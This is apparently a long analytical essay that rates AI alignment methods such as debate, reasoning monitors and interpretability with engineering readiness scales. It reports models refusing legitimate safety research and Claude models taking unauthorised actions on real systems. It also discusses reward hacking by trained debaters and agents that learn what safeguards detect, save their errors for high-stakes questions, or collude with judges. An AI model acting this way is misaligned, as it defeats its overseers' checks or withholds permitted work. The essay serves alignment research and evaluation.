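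*A synthesis of evidence for policy from behavioural science during COVID-19* (Ruggeri, Stock and Haslam, 2023) later checked 19 claims from the April 2020 paper against 747 articles. Two teams totalling 72 reviewers found evidence on 18 of the claims, and both judged that it supported 16. Collins (2023) was less impressed in *Behavioral science policy recommendations early in the pandemic were LARGELY CORRECT*, completing that title with "if you ignore those that were not".

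The scale could still have been useful even if most of the advice was right, because a true claim scores low if nobody has tested it thoroughly. Deciding what to do until someone does is harder. Nautilus' *How the pandemic has tested behavioral science* describes this as balancing the pros and cons of acting on imperfect evidence.

That balance depends on what people would do differently. A hospital loses little by putting up a hand-washing poster that turns out not to work, as long as it keeps its other precautions. Similarly, an experimental AI monitor carries little risk as a backup, but a lot if a company gives a model more freedom because of it.

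### How far a few cases can support a rule

In both Strategic Computing and the National Ignition Campaign, managers set a date for something nobody yet knew how to do, based on forecasts from the researchers who would have to do it. The forecasts were wrong, but managers could not tell this from the dates until the work was well under way. The Manhattan Project also faced unknowns, but its managers pursued several alternatives at once and changed their plans when one failed.

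A few cases can disprove a universal claim. The speech recognition project met its goal, so research plans with deadlines do not always fail. The ignition campaign missed its deadline despite an exact target and a $3.5 billion machine, so clear goals and generous funding do not guarantee a discovery on time.

It is much harder to estimate how often such plans work. Two of Strategic Computing's four AI abilities met their goals. Even if those four were a random sample of research goals with target dates, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 7 to 93 percent. They were not a random sample, and neither were the other cases here, which are well documented partly because they were large, expensive and either famous or controversial.

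Planned projects also can't be compared fairly with unplanned research. Bowen points out in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no financial support while DARPA was spending huge sums on AI, and wonders what might have happened if DARPA had funded networking instead. But Bowen could pick out the Web because it succeeded. Many other unplanned projects of the time came to nothing, and nobody recorded them as missing deadlines because they had never announced any.

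The cases better support a narrower rule about forecasts. When a schedule includes a discovery, managers should ask people outside the project how likely it is and what to do if it does not come. The Department of Energy asked its reviewers to estimate that probability four months before the ignition deadline. The estimate would have been more useful in the mid-2000s, when officials were still writing the plan.

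## Whether solved parts combine into a safe system

Strategic Computing produced a working speech recogniser and useful components for a pilot's assistant, but DARPA never joined its technologies into the machine intelligence it had set out to build. Alignment researchers might similarly prove that a training method rewards honesty and build a monitor that catches most bad behaviour, and still not have a safe system.

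### Scoring the links

A readiness level describes a single technology. Two radios can both be at TRL 9 and still be unable to communicate with each other. *System Maturity Indices for Decision Support in the Defense Acquisition Process* (Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues, 2008) therefore gives each link between two technologies its own score, the integration readiness level (IRL). At IRL 1, engineers have identified the interface. At IRL 3 the two technologies have a common language, at IRL 6 they can exchange and interpret the information they need, and at IRL 9 the link has worked in a real mission.

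The system readiness level (SRL) combines both kinds of score into a number between 0 and 1. Engineers first divide every TRL and IRL by 9. The score for component i is then

SRLᵢ = (sum of IRLᵢⱼ × TRLⱼ over its links) / nᵢ,

where nᵢ is the number of links that component i has. This includes a link to itself, which normally scores 9. The SRL of the whole system is the plain average of the component scores.

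Suppose three components are at TRLs 9, 6 and 3. The link between the first and second scores 6, the link between the second and third scores 3, and the first and third are not connected.

| Component | Calculation | Score | Score if the first link rises to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (TRL 9) | (1 × 1 + 6/9 × 6/9) / 2 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Second (TRL 6) | (6/9 × 1 + 1 × 6/9 + 3/9 × 3/9) / 3 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
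| Third (TRL 3) | (3/9 × 6/9 + 1 × 3/9) / 2 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Whole system | Average of the three | 0.49 | 0.57 |

The system's score rises from 0.49 to 0.57, although the third component and its link are as immature as before. If that component is essential, the system is no closer to working.

The instructions for the index are also ambiguous. Sauser and colleagues write that a pair of technologies with no planned link should get a 9, but in their example, a ship with 20 technologies, they give such pairs a 0 and leave them out of the count. Using a 9 would raise the three-part system's score from 0.49 to 0.53, even though nothing in the system had changed. The ship scores 0.763, which they place in the development phase. Their ranges for the two phases overlap, so this score would also fit the production phase, even though some of the ship's technologies are at TRL 6 and some of its links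 are at IRL 5.

Kujawski (2010), in *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index*, objects to the arithmetic. TRLs and IRLs are ordinal, so they put things in order but don't measure the distance between them. A system with technologies at levels 9 and 3 has a higher average than one with technologies at levels 6 and 5, by 6 to 5.5. But if level 3 counts as only 1.5, because most of the hard work comes after it, the levels stay in the same order and the second system is ahead, by 5.5 to 5.25.

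Kujawski also tried the index on a three-part example much like one in *System Readiness Level Update* (2009) from INCOSE, the professional society for systems engineers. The components were at TRLs 9, 6 and 6, and one link was at IRL 1, meaning engineers had barely identified the interface. The index was 0.52. It rose to 0.58 when Kujawski added a perfect link between the first and third components, even though the bad link remained and the engineers had one more connection to maintain. Kujawski would instead report the lowest TRL and the lowest IRL, which are 6 and 1 here. For the system in the table, they are 3 and 3 both before and after the improvement.

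Sauser replied by email that the index was working well for the people who used it. That may be true, since discussing the links could help a team whatever the final number is. In a later list of lessons, Sauser reports that programmes tend to play down integration and so overestimate their maturity, and that the scoring leads to useful discussions. INCOSE (2026) still describes the index in its training slides, but notes that the definitions of its levels don't always match the mathematics. A planner could sensibly keep the link scores and drop the average.

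### Claims and safeguards

An alignment planner would also be tempted to average. When a safety argument's conclusion depends on five claims, one very weak claim leaves it poorly supported, even if the other four are strong and the average looks fairly good.

Suppose that each of the five claims is 90 percent likely to be true. If they are independent, the chance that all five are true is

0.9⁵ = 59 percent.

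If five claims each have a 10 percent chance of being false, the chance that all five are true can be anywhere from 50 to 90 percent. It is 50 percent if no two claims are ever false together, because the chances of failure then add up, and 90 percent if the claims are always all true or all false.

Layered safeguards are less effective when they share failures. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions, and one catch is enough to stop an action. If the misses are independent, 0.1 percent of dangerous actions get past all three. If all three miss the same actions, 10 percent get past, the same as with one safeguard.

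Even a small overlap in what the safeguards miss matters. If 1 percent of dangerous actions are of a kind that no safeguard can detect, and the other misses are independent, about 1.1 percent of dangerous actions get through. That is roughly 11 times as many as if all misses were independent. Almost all of them are of the undetectable kind, so improving any one safeguard on the other 99 percent would hardly help.

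These calculations treat dangerous actions as if they occurred at random, but a capable, misaligned system could choose them. The safeguards would probably catch a careless agent long before it tried the one bad action in 1,000 that gets past all three. An agent that had worked out what each safeguard detects could behave well until it had a chance to take such an action. The 10 percent miss rates would still be correct for the mix of actions in the tests, but all three safeguards would miss every bad action this agent took.

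The safeguards might also be too similar to the agent, because it is convenient to build the agent, its opponent in debate and the judge from similar models. Buhl and colleagues worry that a judge model could deliberately misrepresent what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. They also note that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating, because they are likely to make the same choices.

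### Obfuscated arguments

Debate is a good test of whether solved parts combine, because different groups have worked on its theory, judges and training. By 2026, some groups had begun to combine this work.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judge, often on physics problems. The researchers repeatedly changed the rules to stop tricks that dishonest debaters had found. When debaters gave evasive answers, the researchers made them state separate claims and then examined one in detail. When debaters used an ambiguous phrase and later picked whichever meaning suited them, the researchers introduced cross-examination, which let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater from earlier in the debate that did not know what had happened since.

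The one trick that survived all the changes was the obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither debater can find. A dishonest debater builds one from many independent subclaims, each of which would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and has an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten such subclaims are all true is about one in 1,000, so at least one is almost certainly false, but the debater has no idea which.

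The honest opponent can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest critic would say the same about a long and correct argument, so the judge cannot tell the two cases apart. Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments on the physics questions were long too. Two had about 30 steps with less than half the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a step to reach the right verdict.

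Factoring gives a cleaner example. If a number is the product of two large primes, a quick test will show that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater can still claim that it is prime, divide the smaller numbers into ranges, and say that no range contains a factor. One of those statements is false, but to find out which, the opponent would have to factor the number, and no known method is fast enough to do that if the primes are large enough. Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument, but they saw no general way to recognise the physics arguments.

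### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed who has to find the flaw. As in the safety case sketch, one debater (the prover) offers subclaims and the other (the estimator) gives each a probability. The prover then has to choose a subclaim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The process repeats on that subclaim until the debate reaches a question that a person can answer. The prover earns a reward only by predicting the direction of the estimator's error.

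Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover will probably choose a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point and the reward shrinks with it, so obfuscation is no longer worthwhile.

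The guarantee for honest provers needs two main assumptions. The first is that the AI can answer every subclaim that its honest argument relies on. The second is stability, which the sketch also needed. In exact terms, if each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, then the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most

ρ × ε,

where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. If two-thirds of published studies support a drug and the conclusion depends on the majority, ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support it, one bad study can reverse the majority, and ρ is 50. The five claims in the safety argument above have a ρ of 5, which is why a 10 percent chance of error in each could become a 50 percent chance of error in the conclusion.

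The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even correct ones. This makes debate less useful but not less safe. It also rules out many long chains of reasoning in which every step has to hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checkable proofs for mathematical steps and saving debate for looser kinds of evidence. A long safety case may not suit either method well, because it has many claims that all have to hold and few that anyone can prove.

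The original proof contained a mistake in the definition of stability. Three computer scientists at Austin and Berkeley found and corrected it, and they became co-authors of the corrected version, which appeared in July 2026. They then helped write up a stronger result. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the critic can either show that the other debater's argument is too sensitive to small errors or pick a subclaim to examine.

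The drug example shows why this works. Suppose that a debater says two-thirds of the studies support the drug, when in fact there is no majority. At least one-sixth of all the studies must then be wrongly counted as support. A critic who picks at random from the supposed supporters has at least a

(1/6) / (2/3) = 25 percent

chance of finding a bad one. The chance is 1/ρ at each level of the argument, so for an argument with d levels the critic needs roughly ρᵈ attempts. With three levels, 99 subclaims at each and a ρ of 4, that is about 64 attempts, while checking everything would take about 970,000.

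The earlier guarantee held on average over many questions, and the estimator's winning strategy could depend on what the prover was doing. In the new protocol, honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. Both protocols cover the same class of problems. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions but whose workings are unknown. Doing substantially better would require knowing something about how people judge.

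Another theorem is harder to combine with these. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove that a judge needs to read very little of a debate. If a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs at most

log₂ s + 3

bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. One debater writes out the value of every gate, the other points to an error, and the judge checks that one place. But the proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so they could always find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. A developer with real models cannot take the 23 bits from this theorem and the protection against obfuscation from the others, and claim both.

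### Debates with real judges

The theorems describe what an ideal player would do if the judge answers the final question correctly. Experiments with people have given less clear results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 participants in total. Non-experts chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

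Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When participants questioned a single AI adviser instead, accuracy did not improve. Debate helped people correct themselves, but 57.6 percent is not far above the 50 percent they would get by guessing, and it is well below the reliable judgement that the theorems assume.

Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people to 65.3 percent, but no method of combining AI judges significantly improved the group's accuracy, even with more judges. As with layered safeguards, the problem is that combining judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. Three judges who are each right 80 percent of the time give a correct majority about 90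 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80 percent of the time if their errors are identical.

The debaters in these experiments were not trained to win, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train for this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. At Google DeepMind, they trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge and its verdicts as the reward. With no opponent, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task better. When they trained the model to criticise solutions as well as write them, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

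| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers as the reward | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the first and third methods. The gain is only two percentage points, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. The steady accuracy matters more in practice, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

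The experiment meets part of the requirement for moving debate from TRL 3 to TRL 4 in the illustrative ratings. The researchers used debate to train a capable model on hard problems whose answers they knew, and training raised the model's accuracy even in runs where they told it to behave badly. To meet the rest of the requirement, an experiment would have to train a debater hard to win with false arguments and show that an honest opponent still tended to beat it.

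But in early runs, the critic learned to exploit the judge's bias towards longer text. It wrote more and more, and soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was correct. Limiting the critic to 150 words solved this but also prevented it from making a more detailed case. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably exploit the judge unless restricted. They also describe an experiment by Wells and others in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

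A judge's accuracy before the debaters are trained is a poor guide to its accuracy after they have learned from thousands of its verdicts. In Sauser's terms, the judge and the debaters could each have a fairly high TRL while the link between them scored very low.

### Where the errors fall

A low error rate, ε, gives little assurance of safety if a model can choose which questions to get wrong, as with the agent that could save up its errors for a single run. Suppose ε is 0.5 percent and developers ask the model 10,000 questions, 50 of which concern whether its successor is safe to release. The model can make 50 mistakes within its limit. If they fall at random, the developers should expect about 0.25 mistakes among the 50 release questions. But to get an unsafe successor released, the model could answer all 50 wrongly and every other question correctly, and its error rate would still be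 0.5 percent.

Buhl and colleagues propose an extra check: debating an important research paper several times and using it only if it passes every time. Like independent safeguards, repeated debates quickly remove random mistakes. But a falsehood that the judge is systematically inclined to believe may pass every debate, and a model choosing where to err would look for such falsehoods.

They do see some grounds for hope, because people may make fewer mistakes about things that matter a great deal. The errors left after training would then be mostly unimportant. Nobody has shown this, and a model trying to cause harm would look for exceptions.

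The guarantee from Li and colleagues is that honesty is the best strategy for every question, but a trained model that plays almost perfectly can still depart from that strategy on a few. The sketch's first claim, that the model has learned the game well, would therefore have to hold even for the rare, important questions where mistakes are hardest to detect.

### Which parts were separate

UK AISI expected most of its subproblems to be independent, and for obfuscated arguments this has largely been true. The theorists needed no trained model or experiments on people, and researchers from outside the original team could find a mistake in the proof, correct it and improve on the result. Carro's group could measure human judgement using existing models, without waiting for the theory.

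The subproblems became harder to separate as people got closer to a usable method. The judge is the clearest case, because training changes what the judge has to withstand, and the judge's weaknesses determine what the training rewards. Li and colleagues have now also shown that the theory can't advance much further without assumptions about how people judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) begins to add such assumptions by allowing for a person who sometimes carries out a check incorrectly. It states its guarantees in terms of two error rates that have to come from the particular application, and it covers one AI adviser rather than two debaters.

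The best rules for a debate may also depend on who judges it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement together. With one pair of advisers, the weakest judges did 6.3 percent better on average under the collaborative procedure, while two stronger groups did 3.7 and 2.8 percent worse. A team that chose its procedure before its judge could easily choose the wrong procedure.

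In one case, a protocol that dealt with one problem brought back another that had already been solved. Barnes and Christiano had used cross-examination to stop debaters from changing the meaning of a word partway through a debate. Prover-estimator debate addresses obfuscation but has no cross-examination, so Buhl and colleagues warn that a prover could define a term differently in different subclaims and make an invalid argument look sound. No protocol yet handles both problems, but they hope a later one will combine the two solutions.

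A system may also remain unsafe even if the honesty problem is solved perfectly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that debaters can answer honestly, follow the rules and still pursue a hidden objective, for instance by using the transcript to disclose information they should have kept private.

Any combination that works would also need retesting as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best for a given gap in ability between overseer and system. In all four games, oversight succeeded less often as the system grew stronger.

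## Whether maturity can be measured before the system exists

A technique's readiness rating on one AI system may not apply to a stronger one. A developer can't use debate's rating on current models to judge whether it is ready to supervise systems far more capable than their overseers. That would require testing debate on such systems, which don't exist yet.

### The missing test environment

TRLs 5 and 6 require tests in a relevant environment, and TRL 7 requires a prototype that works in the operational environment. Suppose a method is meant to keep a system honest when the system understands its work better than anyone checking it. The system itself is the most demanding part of the method's environment, so a test on a weaker system leaves out what is most likely to make the method fail.

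At some tasks, models already outperform the people checking them, but the argument concerns systems that do so in most of their work. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, judged in June that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

Building a more capable system to test the method would be dangerous. If the method failed, the developer would have a very capable system working against its instructions, which is the harm the method was meant to prevent. Containment would reduce the danger, but good behaviour in a locked datacentre with nothing valuable in reach is weak evidence of what the system would do with real access, where it might have opportunities that containment removes.

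Containment can also fail by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The models had instructions saying they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents and missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The same mistake could do much more damage with a much more capable system.

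### Why spacecraft are easier

Space agencies also rely on equipment they could not fully test. When NASA landed the Curiosity rover on Mars in 2012, a rocket-powered crane lowered it to the ground on cables. Engineers could not rehearse the whole landing on Earth, where gravity is stronger and the air much denser. They tested the parts separately and used physics to work out what the results meant for Mars.

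Take the parachute. The load on it depends largely on the pressure of the oncoming air,

½ρv²,

where ρ is the density of the air and v is the speed. Suppose it has to open at 400 metres per second in Martian air with a density of 0.01 kilograms per cubic metre. The pressure is then 800 pascals. At sea level on Earth, air moving at about 37 metres per second produces the same pressure, so engineers can check the parachute's strength in a wind tunnel. The tunnel doesn't reproduce supersonic flow, but engineers know that and can test for it in another way.

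Alignment researchers have no such formula. Nobody knows which test on a present model would strain debate as much as a far more capable debater would. Unlike a parachute in a wind tunnel, a model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better. And if a landing fails, NASA loses a rover, but engineers can study the failure and try again, which may not be possible after an alignment failure in a far more capable system.

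The National Ignition Campaign relied on simulations that proved misleading, even though the physical processes they modelled were well studied. But spacecraft engineers at least have a theory that connects a partial test to real use, and they have checked it many times. Alignment researchers would have to develop such a theory as well as run the test.

### The four methods re-rated

The four methods were rated earlier against present models. The table below gives them new illustrative ratings against systems that are more capable than their overseers at most intellectual work. Evidence that falls between two levels again gets the lower one.

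| Method | Present models | More capable systems | Reason for the new rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | 9 | 2 | People can reward only what looks good to them, and nobody has shown that this produces honesty when they cannot judge the answers |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | 7 | 3 | A weaker model has caught a stronger one cheating, but a more capable system might leave its real reasons out or stop reasoning in readable text |
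| Interpretability | 5 | 2 | Present tools find patterns that researchers can recognise, and a more capable system may use concepts that they cannot |
| Debate | 3 | 3 | The proofs and experiments already deal with judges weaker than the debaters, though the gap in the experiments is small |

Preference training's rating falls furthest because its long record is for an easier task. Interpretability's rating falls because its main result is on models that researchers partly understand, and UK AISI considers it unclear whether the tools will scale to a sufficient understanding of advanced models. Debate's rating stays the same because it was already based on questions people can't check.

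Another panel might give debate a 2 or interpretability a 3, since these levels leave room for judgement. But no method can score above 4 for these systems yet, however well it does in the laboratory, because TRL 5 requires testing in a relevant environment.

### Which evidence carries over

A safety technique's failures on present models usually carry over to more capable models better than its successes do. When OpenAI's researchers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. A more capable model could presumably learn the same thing. But if a monitor catches a present model cheating, that may be because the model is bad at hiding it, and a more capable model might hide it better.

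Proofs carry over to a future system if their assumptions still hold, and so do many engineering facts, such as what a debate costs to run. Measured error rates are much less dependable, because they describe a particular model on a particular set of tasks.

Good behaviour in general has the same weakness. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. These views are consistent if the methods that produced the good behaviour might stop working as models improve.

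A new model generation can therefore lower a method's rating even if nobody has changed the method. The method then needs to return to an earlier level, which Lavin and colleagues call a switchback. Browne and Bailey warn that an AI system that was ready at deployment can become "un-ready" after retraining.

Assessors first need to know how far the new model has moved outside the range in which the method worked, and that is getting harder to measure. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but did not have enough hard tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes a similar problem in February 2026. Models had outgrown most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to rate the risk from automated research as very low. METR did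 not think this evidence adequately supported the rating.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from misaligned autonomous actions at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

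### Three substitutes for the real test

UK AISI acknowledges that alignment experiments usually have to provide evidence about future models, although researchers can run them only on present ones. It proposes three ways to get such evidence.

In sandwiching, people with less expertise supervise a model, and experts check how well they did. For example, people without medical training might answer medical questions with a model's help, and doctors would mark the answers. If the novices score 50 percent alone and 70 percent with the model, and the doctors score 90 percent, the supervision method has closed half of the gap. People with better access to information can take the experts' place, as in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, where the researchers had the story and the judges did not.

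UK AISI worries that tasks people can easily oversee may also be unusually easy for alignment methods, so sandwiching could systematically hide the ways a method fails. Sandwiching also needs experts who know more than the model, and there will be fewer of them as models improve.

Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. In UK AISI's version, a red team chooses the data and methods for giving a model a bad goal, within a compute limit. Other researchers then apply the alignment method without knowing what the red team did, and measure how much of the bad behaviour remains. This tests the method on a model that actually has a bad goal.

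A goal that a red team adds with limited computing power may be easier to remove than one that develops over a full training run. Suppose a method succeeds on all 20 model organisms in a test. At 95 percent confidence, its failure rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, and that figure applies only to goals like the ones the red team thought of. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* seems to allow for this. It concludes overall that unknown, severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", but says that Anthropic's experience with deliberately bad training supports only "somewhat unlikely".

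The third substitute is a theoretical argument that a method will keep working on tasks too hard for people to supervise. Researchers then test the argument's assumptions on present models, perhaps without needing any superhuman tasks. For instance, prover-estimator debate assumes stability, so UK AISI suggests making small changes to the inputs of human and AI judges and measuring how much their answers change.

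This approach is the most promising of the three because it is meant to provide what spacecraft engineers already have, a theory that connects the test to the real system. But it is also the easiest to get wrong without noticing. Current arguments might pass the stability test while longer arguments from a more capable debater fail it. Someone also has to check the theory, and the first prover-estimator proof contained a mistake. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* lists published research on alignment safety cases and notes that none of it has been formally peer reviewed, probably because the field moves so fast.

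Sandwiching experiments and model organisms, both substitutes for a system that doesn't exist yet, have partly complementary weaknesses. An ordinary sandwiching experiment reproduces the gap in knowledge between supervisor and model, but normally uses a model that isn't deliberately deceptive. A model organism may be deliberately deceptive, but usually has no more knowledge of the task than the researchers do. Researchers could combine the two by having novices supervise such a model on questions that only experts can answer. This would be a better test than either alone, but it would still be limited to questions that some people can answer.

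### Testing for research sabotage

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research. Buhl and colleagues' debate sketch was meant to rule out this danger, among others.

Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company. It had to improve, change or monitor a model's behaviour, and could sabotage the task by doing it badly. Souly and colleagues varied the purpose of the research, the work involved, whether the assistant was studying itself, and whether it worked alone or with a user. Some purposes, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, were meant to provoke resistance.

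Sonnet 4.5 ran the simulation, writing the user's messages and the results of the assistant's tool calls. It could also rewind a conversation and try another approach. Earlier simulations often looked unrealistic, so Souly and colleagues had examined how the programming tool Claude Code works and copied its tools and prompts.

The study found no confirmed sabotage. An automated judge flagged a few cases, but people reviewed a sample of these and decided that all were false alarms. The Opus 4.5 preview and Sonnet 4.5 did often refuse to help. They objected to some of the research, said that an AI system should not take part in its own training, or asked for more human oversight. Outside the study, Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help format text containing the study's scenarios, on the grounds that the research involved deception. Open refusal is much safer than secret sabotage, but it would hinder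 efforts to automate alignment research.

The results on test awareness make the clean record harder to interpret. Souly and colleagues separated two clues that might reveal a test: an unrealistic environment and an unusual task. To check the environment, they ran ordinary programming tasks through the simulation and asked models to distinguish the results from UK AISI's real use of Claude Code. The best model was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models could distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real use much more easily, often because the tasks were sensitive.

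A model's suspicion about a task would not matter if the same task made it equally suspicious in real use. But companies probably do not yet give models many of these high-stakes tasks, so Souly and colleagues had no real examples for comparison. The environment was missing here too, even though the models already exist.

Souly and colleagues also warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model would sabotage real work, and the test catches any saboteur that doesn't hold back. A clean result lowers that chance to about 5 percent if half of all saboteurs would hold back during a test, but only to 9.5 percent if 95 percent would. Souly and colleagues expect future models to recognise their scenarios more easily, so the same clean result would be weaker evidence that a model is safe.

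Claude Mythos 5, a later model, did worse in a different kind of test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how UK AISI asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The sabotage study tested other models on other tasks, so this result does not contradict it, but it is a reason not to extend the study's result to new models or tasks.

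### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. One of its main claims was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight unnoticed. Models with such capabilities could hide severe misalignment, so the fact that Anthropic has not seen any is useful evidence if this claim is true.

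In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

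METR had raised similar doubts before. METR (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because of its limited capabilities, but thought the model could be reasoning in misaligned ways without this being obvious from the evaluations. When METR (2026) reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of tests might have weakened the alignment assessment.

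These reviews give reassurance about the models they cover but don't support a higher readiness level for any alignment method. If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, its safety doesn't show whether its training worked. That kind of safety also disappears as models become more capable. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

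### When a score becomes a target

Publishing readiness scores could make them less accurate. If a company can't release a model until its safety methods reach TRL 7, its staff have a strong reason to produce evidence of TRL 7, and the quickest way to produce it may not make the model safer. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic defines misalignment as something hidden that people may not be able to observe. Any score has to use something observable instead.

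This can cause trouble even if nobody cheats. Suppose a team tries ten versions of a monitor, each of which truly catches 80 percent of bad actions, and tests each on a different set of 50 cases. The highest-scoring version will usually score about 88 percent by luck. If the team publishes that figure, the monitor will appear to have improved when it hasn't.

Training a model on the score is worse. According to Mowshowitz, the report discloses that Anthropic exposed models' written reasoning to quite a lot of grading pressure, which could teach a model to hide its real reasons, as in OpenAI's experiment. The monitor would then report fewer problems and seem more mature while becoming less useful.

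The sabotage study contains a measure that could easily mislead in this way. Without written reasoning, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7 percent of cases, compared with 26.5 percent for Sonnet 4.5. A company could present the lower rate as progress, but when Souly and colleagues asked the models directly to pick out the tests, the preview did no worse than Sonnet 4.5, and slightly better in some settings.

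Independent assessors could help by choosing the tests after the company has finished the method, keeping the cases secret and replacing them for each new model. They could also ask how many versions the company tried. They would need access to the company's systems and the freedom to publish unfavourable results.

METR's arrangements with Anthropic show how much the terms can vary. The October review was fairly lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Even this limited access was useful, because examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

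As Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported for a Japanese news site, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has. Anthropic cannot veto METR's analysis of the risks, but it can remove confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely and say what kinds of evidence were missing. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement on that evidence, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's judgement of itself.

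### Reporting that a method is not yet testable

A defender of readiness levels can reply that the scale can still be useful. It is meant to show managers what nobody has demonstrated yet, and "not yet testable" would be an accurate and informative entry. GAO already lets assessors decline to assign a level when the tests were too unlike real use.

This is a good reply, provided assessors have to justify the entry as carefully as they would a number. Otherwise a company could use the entry to avoid a low score. The example below shows what a record for debate might contain.

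| What the record needs | Example for debate |
|---|---|
| The purpose and the systems it covers | Honest answers from systems more capable than their judges at most intellectual work |
| The highest level shown so far | TRL 3, with the models and dates of the experiments |
| The features of the missing environment | Debaters that understand the question far better than the judge, have trained hard to win and could gain something real by lying |
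| Substitute evidence and its gaps | Experiments with weaker judges on problems with known answers; proofs that assume stable arguments |
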